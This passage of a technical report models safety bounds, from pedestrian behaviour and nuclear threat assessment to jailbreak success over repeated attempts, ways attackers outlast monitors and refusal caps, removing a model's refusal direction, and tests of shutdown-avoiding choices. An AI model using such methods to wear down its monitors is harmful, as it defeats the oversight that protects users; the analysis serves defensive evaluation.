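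Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond had no such protection. An automatic system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognize the problem and begin to counter it within about four seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

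Indonesian investigators of the first crash concluded that the assumptions about pilot response had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests had not revealed this because they reproduced the unwanted movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure also set off a continuous stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose several apparent problems at once. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

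Both numbers describe a typical person in an expected situation. The walking speed works tolerably well because the standard lists exceptions and adds distance. The four-second assumption failed because the event that made a fast response necessary also made it less likely. Averaging over more pilots in the same simplified simulator would not have corrected that. Boeing's redesign made MCAS less dependent on the assumption. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

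### Why one percentile for everyone misleads

A bound at the 99.99 percent quantile of all behavior does not protect everyone equally. Suppose adults exceed a car's assumed pedestrian speed once in 100,000 encounters and children once in 100. If just under 1 percent of a city's pedestrians are children, the citywide rate is one in 10,000, which matches the bound. Outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, the rate is one in 200, or 50 times as high, and a breach there would do the most harm.

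Behavior also depends on whether people have a reason to act. Certad and colleagues found that the least braking by a vehicle behind the car was 0.0001 m/s², which is practically none. Most drivers in the video had no need to brake. If designers used this value as the bound, they would have to assume that nobody behind the car ever slows down. They need the distribution of braking among drivers who had a reason to brake, which is a much smaller sample.

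The chances of exceeding bounds on separate quantities can also add up. Certad and colleagues list nine bounds for a pedestrian crossing the road. If pedestrians exceed each bound in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, they exceed at least one of the nine in up to 9 of every 1,000.

Several moderately extreme behaviors can also combine to produce an outcome that none would produce alone. Suppose a human driver follows 60 m behind an automated car, both travelling at 30 m/s, and the automated car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s².

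| The driver behind | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 0.92 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 28 m | Stops in time |
| Reacts in 1.76 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 53 m | Stops in time |
| Reacts in 0.92 s, brakes at 5 m/s² | 43 m | Stops in time |
| Reacts in 1.76 s, brakes at 5 m/s² | 68 m | Crashes |

A designer who tested slow reactions and gentle braking separately would conclude that 60 m is enough. If one driver in 100 reacts that slowly and one in 20 brakes that gently, the combination occurs once in 2,000 cases when the two are independent. The two are probably related, because a tired or drunk driver is more likely to do both. If every slow-reacting driver also braked gently, the combination would occur once in 100 cases. Designers should therefore estimate the combined outcome, such as the gap needed, from complete recordings of individual drivers whenever they can.

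The recordings also have to include the kinds of people the system will encounter. A drone above a university campus on weekdays films few small children. Laboratory volunteers are usually healthy adults who know that someone is watching. Daytime traffic has fewer drunk drivers than traffic at two in the morning. Recording for more hours under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't add the missing people, so a developer needs to seek them out or assign them a separate, deliberately cautious bound.

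### How people adapt to a cautious car

Every measurement so far comes from people dealing mostly with human drivers, who may be distracted, impatient or unwilling to stop. A pedestrian deciding whether to step out weighs the time saved against the risk. If $b$ is the benefit of crossing now, $p$ the chance that the car fails to stop and $c$ the cost of being hit, stepping out pays when

$$b > p\,c.$$

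A car that always stops when it can makes $p$ very small, so people will cross for smaller benefits. The urban planner Adam Millard-Ball analyzed this as a game of chicken and predicted that pedestrians would learn they can safely walk in front of automated cars, which would slow the cars in busy cities. The envelope would then cause more of the behavior that its designers had measured as rare.

The best experimental evidence that people respond to safety equipment in this way concerns drivers. In the 1980s, researchers followed a taxi fleet in Munich in which some cars had anti-lock brakes and otherwise identical ones did not. The cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. Observers who rode along without telling the drivers their purpose found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. These drivers had apparently offset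 much of the extra safety by driving faster or less carefully.

Evidence about pedestrians is thinner. Researchers at Stanford hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and drove past pedestrians on campus. Most people who believed the car was driverless crossed much as usual. That counts against an immediate change, but these people had no experience of how such a car behaves, and adaptation needs experience. There are also reports of people exploiting the cars once they know them. In San Francisco in September 2024, men stood in front of a Waymo car to pester the passenger for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. Incidents like this prove that some people will do it, though not how many. (Deliberate attackers need a different treatment, because they look for the bound in order to exceed it.)

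Other drivers may adapt to an automated car without ill intent. In their 63 hours of driving, de Gelder and Op den Camp recorded 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour, in front of a human-driven car. Drivers cut in more often when an automated car keeps a longer gap. The number of breaches per hour rises with the number of cut-ins, even if each driver who cuts in behaves as before.

A developer can measure adaptation only after release, because people have not encountered the system before then. It can record how often people step out or cut in front of the cars each month in each district, and compare districts where the cars are new with those where they are familiar. A steady rise where the cars are familiar would be a reason to revise the bound before any serious breach occurs. Designers could also make the car less predictable or more assertive, as human drivers are, but that would deliberately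 raise $p$ for everyone, including a child who steps out by mistake.

### Fixed bounds or bounds that depend on context

A fixed bound can be too cautious in one situation and useless in another. Liu and colleagues tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in 14 simulated traffic situations. For cut-ins, they graded each test by comparing the braking it required with what human drivers did in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The system never crashed in the cut-in tests, but in 81 percent of them it overreacted before the other car entered its lane. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it crashed in 79 percent of the tests. Making the whole system more cautious would have worsened the overreaction and probably would not have been the right fix for the crashes.

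IEEE 3321 recommends bounds that depend on context. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) argues for a similar approach to detecting danger. It estimates how close road users normally come to each other in a given context, so a distance that is ordinary in a traffic jam can be alarming at high speed.

Setting a separate bound for each context leaves less data for each one. If de Gelder and Op den Camp had split their 1,300 decelerations evenly among three kinds of road, each wet or dry, they would have had about 217 in each group. The hardest tenth of a group would be 22 decelerations, barely above the minimum of about 20 for fitting a tail. Hierarchical models like those of Yue and colleagues ease this problem by pooling information across similar places, but there is still little data for rare contexts.

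The car also has to recognize the context. Suppose that near schools, pedestrians exceed the ordinary speed bound in one of 100 encounters and a special school bound in one of 100,000. If the car fails to recognize a school zone 1 percent of the time, its breach rate there is about 1.1 in 10,000, 11 times what the designers intended. The car would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 school zones before those misses caused fewer breaches than pedestrians exceeding the school bound in zones it recognizes.

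Fixed bounds avoid this failure, and inspectors can check them easily, which partly explains why ISO 13855 uses one. They suit simple physical quantities in places where someone controls who enters. On public roads, a sensible compromise is to start with a wide fixed bound and narrow it only when the car has good evidence that the situation is safer, such as being on a motorway with no pedestrian access. If the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, the car returns to the wide bound. A recognition error then usually causes only some delay. The bound is too narrow only when the car wrongly judges a situation to be safer, so designers can concentrate their testing on how often that happens.

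## Setting bounds on adversaries

Unlike a pedestrian who steps in front of an automated car, an attacker wants the envelope to fail and looks for the behavior that its designers left out, so records of past attacks are a poor basis for a bound. Designers can instead try to bound the *adversary budget*, which is the attempts, money, time, access and knowledge that they assume an attacker has. Some parts of that budget are much easier to bound than others, and a limit that holds this year may not hold next year.

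### Why past frequencies are not enough

A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach and saw no fundamental difference between an expert's probability for an attack and one for a natural disaster. Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, because attackers can respond to the defender's estimates.

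Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking may avoid the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker then picks the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen. In a rejoinder to critics, Brown and Cox point out that such a ranking can be less accurate than a random guess.

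Attackers also choose the weakest point. Suppose an agent can receive instructions by ten routes, and its monitor misses 0.01 percent of malicious instructions on nine of them and 10 percent on the tenth. Tests spread evenly over the routes would show a miss rate of about 1 percent, but an attacker who finds the weak route succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the weak point changes from day to day, an attacker can wait for a day when the monitor is easier to get past, so the success rate of past attacks depends partly on how patient those attackers were. An attack method with no recorded successes can become common soon after someone publishes it.

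Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants the one more likely to succeed, so the defender expects B. But an attacker who first discovers that B would fail will switch to A. The table gives the expected deaths, assuming that an attacker who learns that both would work picks A.

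| Defense | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting against B is best only if the attacker learns nothing more. A defender who cannot tell what the attacker will learn has no single correct probability to use. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities that fit the known facts (an "uncertainty set") and choosing the defense whose worst expected loss is smallest. In this example, that defense is light protection against both attacks. If the attacker turns out to know no more than the defender, it results in 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting against B. The National Academies had earlier made a related criticism of the US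 government's bioterrorism assessment, finding that trees of event probabilities alone were not enough to model intelligent adversaries.

### What a defender can still bound

None of this means that attackers are beyond measurement. An attacker can change targets at will but cannot choose to have more money or time. A server can count requests whatever their senders intend. For one fixed method used against one fixed system, the success rate is an ordinary frequency, which testers can estimate by repeating the attack. Designers can therefore split the risk in the same way as for other breaches:

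$$P(\text{success}) \le P(\text{attacker exceeds the budget}) + P(\text{success of the best attack within it}).$$

The first term still requires a judgment about who might attack. Testers can estimate the second term only for attacks they know, and the most effective attack may be one nobody has thought of. The case for setting bounds is therefore strong for an adversary's attempts and access, weaker for their money, and weakest for their knowledge.

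### The nuclear design basis threat

US nuclear regulators have used a bound on attackers' capability since the late 1970s. The *design basis threat* describes the attack that a power plant must be able to withstand, including the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb, and help from an insider. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat.

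NRC analysts read intelligence reports and screen each capability that attackers have shown. They first drop any that the design basis threat already includes, or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they consider which groups have used the capability and how often, how easy it is to obtain, whether the attacks happened in a stable country or a war zone, and how well guarded the targets were. The commissioners then vote on the analysts' recommendations. Plants write security plans to match the design basis threat, and the NRC tests the plans with mock attacks.

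The design basis threat is smaller than the largest possible attack. It excludes air attacks, which the commissioners consider mainly the government's responsibility, and NRC rules also exempt plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Plants must still take readily available measures to limit the damage from an air attack. Designers of an AI envelope may likewise decide that they cannot stop a foreign intelligence service, but they should then say who is responsible for that threat and still limit what a successful attacker could do.

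Some of the NRC's reasoning concerns what attackers are able to do. Analysts rejected a larger attacking force partly because the authorities would be more likely to discover it before it struck. But much of the evidence still comes from past attacks. The assumed number of attackers is within the range of most known terrorist cells, and analysts dropped some weapons because terrorists had rarely used them. Brown and Cox's objection applies here, since a weapon's rarity offers little protection if plants have no defense against it. The NRC keeps the details secret, which makes it harder for attackers to plan an attack that just exceeds the bound.

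### How the NRC revised the threat in 2003

The NRC revised the design basis threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. GAO found the revision process generally logical and well defined but criticized two parts of it.

To save time, the analysts had collected comments from the nuclear industry while they were still assessing the threat. The industry's trade body objected to the size of the vehicle bomb in the draft and to several weapons. The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the trade body had proposed and removed some of the weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis and consideration of which defenses were reasonable, and GAO did not claim to have proved otherwise. GAO criticized the process for creating the appearance that industry had influenced what should have been an assessment of terrorists.

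GAO also criticized the commissioners, who removed two more weapons despite strong intelligence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also reduced the weight of equipment they assumed each attacker would carry. They were entitled to consider what private guards could reasonably defend against, but they had no written criteria for "reasonable", such as how much weight to give cost. GAO recommended such criteria largely to limit the commissioners' discretion, and NRC officials objected to detailed criteria for that reason.

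Cost is a legitimate reason to leave a threat out. The trade body estimated that defending against one of the proposed weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. But if cost affects the estimate of what attackers can do, nobody can see which threats the regulator has decided to accept. An AI developer can avoid this by having one team list what attackers can do and another decide, using written criteria, which of those attacks the envelope must withstand. Comparing the two lists then shows which risks the developer has chosen to accept.

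GAO also found problems with testing. By November 2005, the NRC had held its new mock attacks at only 20 of 65 sites. GAO's observers considered the guards' ability to defend one of these plants "at best questionable". The mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so even a perfect result would not have shown what a stronger force could do.

Congress ordered another revision in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the NRC had to consider 12 factors, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed the changes then under discussion, which included attacks by boat and a vehicle bomb coordinated with a second assault. The final 2007 rule still left out attacks from the air.

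### Random, repeated and adaptive attempts

To use a limit on attempts, designers need to know how the chance of success grows with each attempt, which depends on who is trying. *Random* attempts come from ordinary users who cause a failure by accident, so designers can estimate how often this happens by sampling normal traffic. *Repeated* attempts come from someone who makes the same request again, hoping for a different answer. This can work because language models choose their words partly at random. *Adaptive* attempts come from an attacker who uses each result to improve the next try.

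The chance of at least one success grows over independent tries, like the chance of a flood over many years. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show that a 1 percent chance per try becomes about 60 percent over 90 tries. They add that the formula may not hold for adaptive attempts or for requests that differ in difficulty.

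These exceptions change the result in opposite directions. Suppose an adaptive attacker also starts with a 1 percent chance but gains a tenth of a percentage point with every try. The chance of at least one success reaches 60 percent after 34 tries and 99 percent by the 90th. If requests differ in difficulty, the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the success rate per try falls as testing continues.

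A single test can be very misleading. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, and none succeeded on the first try. When they repeated each request 100 times without changing it, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder check, based only on whether an answer contained refusal wording, counted all 50 requests as successful, although some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will flag at least one in about 10 percent of harmless sets of 100.

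### The beta-binomial model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how success accumulates over repeated attempts when requests differ in difficulty. In the model, each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, $\theta$, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The number of successes in $n$ attempts at a request therefore follows a beta-binomial distribution. The researchers count the successes for each request and choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable.

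A request with success chance $\theta$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaged over the beta distribution, the share of requests that survive is, for large $N$, approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The fraction in front does not depend on $N$. If testers have already measured the share $S_n$ of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, they can cancel that fraction and predict

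$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests have a success chance close to zero, and the remaining requests then succeed more slowly. If half of the requests have succeeded by 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the share that has still not succeeded at 10,000 attempts is $0.5 \times (1/100)^{0.4} = 0.079$, so the model predicts that 92 percent will have succeeded.

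| Attempts at each request | All requests equally difficult | Beta-binomial, exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 97% |

Assuming equal difficulty therefore exaggerates the risk at high counts. Testers more commonly understate the risk by measuring each request's success rate and putting it into the formula for independent tries. This treats a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts as impossible to break, even though, by the rule of three, 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3 percent per try.

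Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two language models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, then compared it with the measured share. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. Their worst prediction was 82.5 percent, when the measured share was 88.6 percent.

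These errors are small but mostly on the unsafe side, since the model underestimated the attacker's success in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two. The test also extrapolated only tenfold, while the prediction of 92 percent extrapolates a hundredfold. If the exponent in that example had a standard error of 0.05, the 95 percent interval at 10,000 attempts would run from about 87 to 95 percent, even if the beta distribution were exactly right. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) instead fits a log-normal distribution, under which the exponent changes as attempts accumulate, so its long extrapolations differ from those of the beta distribution.

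The fitted exponent applies only to one set of requests, one model, one attack method and one judge. The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, the method that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the 15th. Designers who test with single attempts may therefore prepare for the wrong attack. The statistical model also assumes that the chance of success stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it does not cover an attacker who learns. It does not estimate how often a service fails on ordinary queries, which requires a sample of those queries.

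### Why a budget bound expires

A fixed budget in dollars buys more AI capability each year. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the lowest cost at which any AI model can reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this cost has been falling 13-fold a year. In one case it fell 725-fold in under 18 months. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

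If AI accounts for most of an attacker's costs, a budget that buys 1,000 attempts today will buy 13,000 in a year. In the beta-binomial example, the share of requests that succeed would rise from 80 to 93 percent. Against a stronger system, the attacker's chance of success would rise by a larger factor, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 13 in 1,000.

Designers can turn this into an expiry date. While the chance of success is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If attempts per dollar grow by a factor of $g$ a year, a safety margin of a factor $m$ lasts

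$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

If AI costs fall 13-fold a year, the average rate, a tenfold margin lasts about 11 months. It lasts six months at 75-fold a year and 18 months at 4.7-fold. Nuclear plants had 18 months to adapt to the design basis threat that the NRC issued in 2003. At the average rate, AI costs would fall 47-fold in that time. Even the two-year window that the UK risk register uses for malicious risks looks long at that pace.

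These dates are rough. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice, and no benchmark in their study measures attacks. Attackers also pay for accounts and people's time, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast. On the other hand, the calculation assumes the attacker makes more attempts of the same quality, and newer models may make better ones.

Bounds on what an adversary knows can fail without such warning. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems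 to those standards in several years' time, but will now do so in the first half of 2027.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", according to the statement. Anyone who assumed that attackers could not break this cryptography was relying on nobody having found the weaknesses yet. A little over four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described other AI-discovered attacks, none of which affected systems in use. A designer who checked the evidence in July would have had little reason to expect the December announcement. An envelope often depends on cryptography without its designers listing it as an assumption, for example when a monitor relies on a signed instruction or a protected log. Designers should list it so that they know which bounds to review after such an announcement, although attackers who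 made the same discovery would probably not announce it.

### Limits that defenders enforce

Nuclear plants enforce some limits on their attackers and assume others. After 2003, they built barriers to keep vehicles at a distance, and inspectors can check those barriers. But plants have to assume a limit on the size of the bomb in the vehicle, because the attacker chooses it. AI safety envelopes also depend on both enforced and assumed limits.

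| Limit | Enforced or assumed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests per account | Enforced | The attacker opens more accounts |
| Text that the monitor reads | Enforced | The attacker takes over a user's account |
| Money | Assumed | A richer attacker appears, or AI gets cheaper |
| Knowledge of attack methods | Assumed | Someone discovers or publishes a new one |
| Inability to break encryption | Assumed | Mathematics advances |

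An enforced limit is better than an assumed one because the defender can test it and it still holds when attackers become richer or cleverer. But it can still depend on an assumed limit, such as the attacker's budget. Suppose a service closes each account after 100 refused requests, a new account costs $5, and the attacker has $10,000. The attacker can open 2,000 accounts and make 200,000 failed attempts. If stricter identity checks raise the price of an account to $50, the total falls to 20,000. Lowering the cap to ten refusals has the same effect but closes the accounts of more innocent users.

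For three of their combinations, Feng and colleagues found that 95 percent of the requests succeeded within 223, 320 and 484 attempts per request. A cap of 500 attempts would therefore have let at least 95 percent of the requests succeed. The model's predictions from the first 200 attempts were 197, 382 and 466. The second was 19 percent too high, and a designer who used it to set a cap would have allowed too many attempts.

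Caps also work less well when the monitor misses many dangerous actions. Claude Code's classifier had a 17 percent miss rate in Anthropic's test. If every dangerous action independently had that chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 43 percent chance of at least one success before the three refusals in a row that stop the agent. With only the session limit of 20 refusals, the chance would be 98 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks an action once will probably block it again, but an adaptive attacker would try different actions.

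At the classifier's 0.4 percent rate of needless blocks, an honest user would be refused 20 times in about 5,000 actions, so a lifetime cap of 20 refusals would eventually lock out most heavy users. If the errors are independent, three needless refusals in a row should be very rare, so a short run of refusals is a better signal of trouble than a high total.

Defenders can count attempts only when those attempts pass through their servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can practice on it as often as their hardware allows, and may find a method that also works on other models. An attacker who already has such a method needs only one attempt, so a cap on attempts gives no protection. Limits on access still help, because an agent that cannot reach the payment system cannot misuse it, however skilled the attacker is.

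## Forecasting rare language model failures from small evaluations

A cap on attempts does not prevent failures that ordinary users trigger with a single query. Designers can estimate how often these failures happen from a sample of queries, but the sample is usually far too small, because developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release and a popular service then answers billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that answers 3,000 test queries without a failure could still fail on 1 in 1,000, which would be a million failures a day at a billion queries a day.

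If testers measure how close each query came to causing a failure, they can use extreme value statistics to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a small evaluation. Hydrologists do the same for floods larger than any in a short record.

### Why a small evaluation misses failures

A failure can be rare because the query is unusual, or because the model gives a harmful answer to a common query only once in thousands of tries. Testers who sample one answer per query can miss both kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of the first kind. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's refusals, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

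Taking larger samples is a slow solution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, for which plain sampling takes too much computing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem in small models. They compared importance sampling, described earlier for traffic simulations, with extrapolation from the model's internal activations. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than extrapolation.

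### Elicitation probability

The *elicitation probability* of a query, $p$, is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A single answer shows only whether the query failed that time, but $p$ is different for a query that fails once in 100 tries and one that fails once in a million, even if testers have never seen either fail. Testers can estimate $p$ by sampling many answers. If they are looking for one particular sentence, they can instead calculate its probability directly from the model.

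This gives designers a severity scale for user behavior, comparable to m/s² for a braking car. The return level for a return period of $n$ queries is the level that one query in $n$ exceeds.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed forecasting that level from the highest values in a small evaluation. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, they first convert it to a score that has no upper limit,

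$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A $p$ of 0.01 becomes a score of −1.53, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. They then assume that in the tail, the logarithm of the exceedance probability falls in a straight line as the score rises:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative. A straight line means an exponential tail, so the method fixes the shape parameter of the scores at zero. Jones and colleagues justify this by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like optimizing for longer. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it does not prove that the tail is straight, and they leave testing other shapes to later work.

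### Fitting and extending the line

The tester scores all $m$ evaluation queries and keeps the ten highest scores. The highest gets an estimated exceedance probability of $1/(m+1)$, the second highest $2/(m+1)$, and so on. She fits the line to these ten points by least squares, with the logarithm of the exceedance probability as the quantity to predict. Setting the exceedance probability to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

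$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = \exp\{-\exp[-\psi(n)]\}.$$

Schwarzer and Niekum use this sign convention. Jones and colleagues subtract $b$ in the corresponding formula instead of adding it, which contradicts the previous line of their derivation.

Suppose that the fitted slope is −4 and the intercept is −12. Among 1,000 queries, the worst is then expected to have a score of $(6.91 - 12)/4 = -1.27$, or a $p$ of about 0.03. (The formula with the wrong sign would give 0.99.)

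| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.27 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | −0.70 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, no query would fail more than about 3 percent of the time, but a deployment of a million queries would probably include one that fails about half the time.

The ten points in this evaluation cover exceedance probabilities from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a single factor of ten. The forecast for a million queries extends the line over three more factors of ten. Ten points are too few to rule out a slope of −3 or −6. If the line passed through the same point at 1 in 1,000, the forecast in the last row of the table would be 0.70 with a slope of −3 and 0.32 with a slope of −6.

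### The worst query and the total number of failures

Besides the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 700,000 fails more than half the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one answer,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

The total number of failures may depend very little on the worst queries. If the line in the example holds for the riskiest 6 percent of queries, the average elicitation probability over all queries is about 0.00015. A million queries, answered once each, would produce about 150 failures, while an evaluation of 1,000 queries would have an 86 percent chance of producing none. Less than 1 percent of the failures would come from queries that fail more than half the time, and about 80 percent from queries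 that fail less than one time in ten, so fixing only the worst queries would hardly reduce the total. Jones and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the chance of at least one failure could be high when no single query was likely to fail. The worst query matters more when someone can repeat or publish it.

Developers who already run a service can estimate common failures more directly by testing a new model on a uniform sample of real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using this method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, it predicted the failure rate after release better than deliberately challenging prompts did. But a uniform sample of practical size contains few of the rarest queries, so it cannot replace a forecast of the tail.

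### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behavior was producing one specific harmful sentence or a key word in it, because calculating the probability of that output takes little compute.

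They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so the middle of the distribution determined the forecast. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
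| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety estimate. But 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of these large misses. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the evaluation grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

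The line fitted to the tail underestimated the worst query in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the curve fitted to all scores. For a designer, this is probably the strongest argument for fitting only the tail.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key information. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among up to 10,000. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, partly because these probabilities were much higher. In cases where a deployment query failed more than half the time but no evaluation query did, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time.

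They also tested behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. System prompts are the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the other curve. A model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

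In all these experiments, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, and the deployment had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would require scoring millions or billions of queries.

### Importance sampling of answers

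The main tests used fixed sentences because estimating $p$ by sampling requires many answers. If a query fails once in 10,000 tries, 500 sampled answers have a 95 percent chance of containing no failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of answers needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

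To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. They then sample answers to the query from the unsafe version, and a second language model judges which are harmful. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 250 harmful answers, with an average weight of 0.0002.

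The unsafe version must still resemble the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the sum. So Angell and colleagues blend the two models' word probabilities, or switch to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

The comparison figures come from 10,000 ordinary answers sampled for each of 313 harmful requests that contained no trick for getting past refusals. The table compares these with a single answer in which the model always picks the most probable next word.

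| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Within 10,000 samples |
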